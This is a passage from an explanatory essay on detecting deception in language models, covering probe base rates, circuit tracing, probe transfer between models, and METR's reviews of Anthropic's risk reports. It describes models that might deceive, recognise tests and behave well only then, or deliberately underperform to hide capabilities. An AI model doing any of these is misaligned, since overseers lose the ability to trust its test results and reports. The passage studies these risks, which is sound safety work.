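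These tools work better together. Suppose that a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. For 100,000 replies, the results depend heavily on how common deception is:

| Deceptive replies | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flagged reply is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

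The flag alone doesn't show whether the assistant probably lied. A law that predicted how often such models deceive would help researchers interpret the flag, even though the law couldn't show whether any single reply was deceptive. Researchers could then trace circuits for some of the flagged replies. Tracing them would also help researchers check whether the probe detects deception or something that accompanied it in the training examples.

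### From one model to the next

Researchers have to retrain a probe for each new model, because the new model's neurons have no obvious counterparts in the old one. Retraining takes little work if the old examples are still suitable, but a more capable model may deceive people in ways those examples don't include. Circuits may also differ between models. Even for modular addition, a modest change in a network's design led it to learn a different method.

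A general principle could help by specifying what stays the same across models, as theory already does for learning rates. Nobody has a similar theory for honesty, so a good result from one model is only a reason to hope for the same from the next.

Developers already rely on this kind of hope to some extent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment (behaviour or aims that the developers did not intend) that nobody has noticed. It bases this argument partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with earlier models would be a poor guide when developers most needed one.

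Anthropic had made a similar argument before. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible, and argued that this assessment also applied to future models within stated limits. Setting limits is better than assuming that every new model will be like the last, but choosing them well requires knowing which differences between models matter.

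### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's August argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

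The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

Limited capabilities had also been part of METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic in 2025. In March 2026, METR (2026) had a different concern about Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

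The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. It also assumes that tests reveal what a model can do. A model that deliberately did badly on tests would look safer than it was, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

Scaling laws might help with safety, even though they reveal little about a single reply. If developers could forecast a model's test scores from its loss, as Kaplan suggests they can to some extent, a score far below the forecast would be a warning. The model might be hiding an ability, or the forecast might be wrong. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out which.
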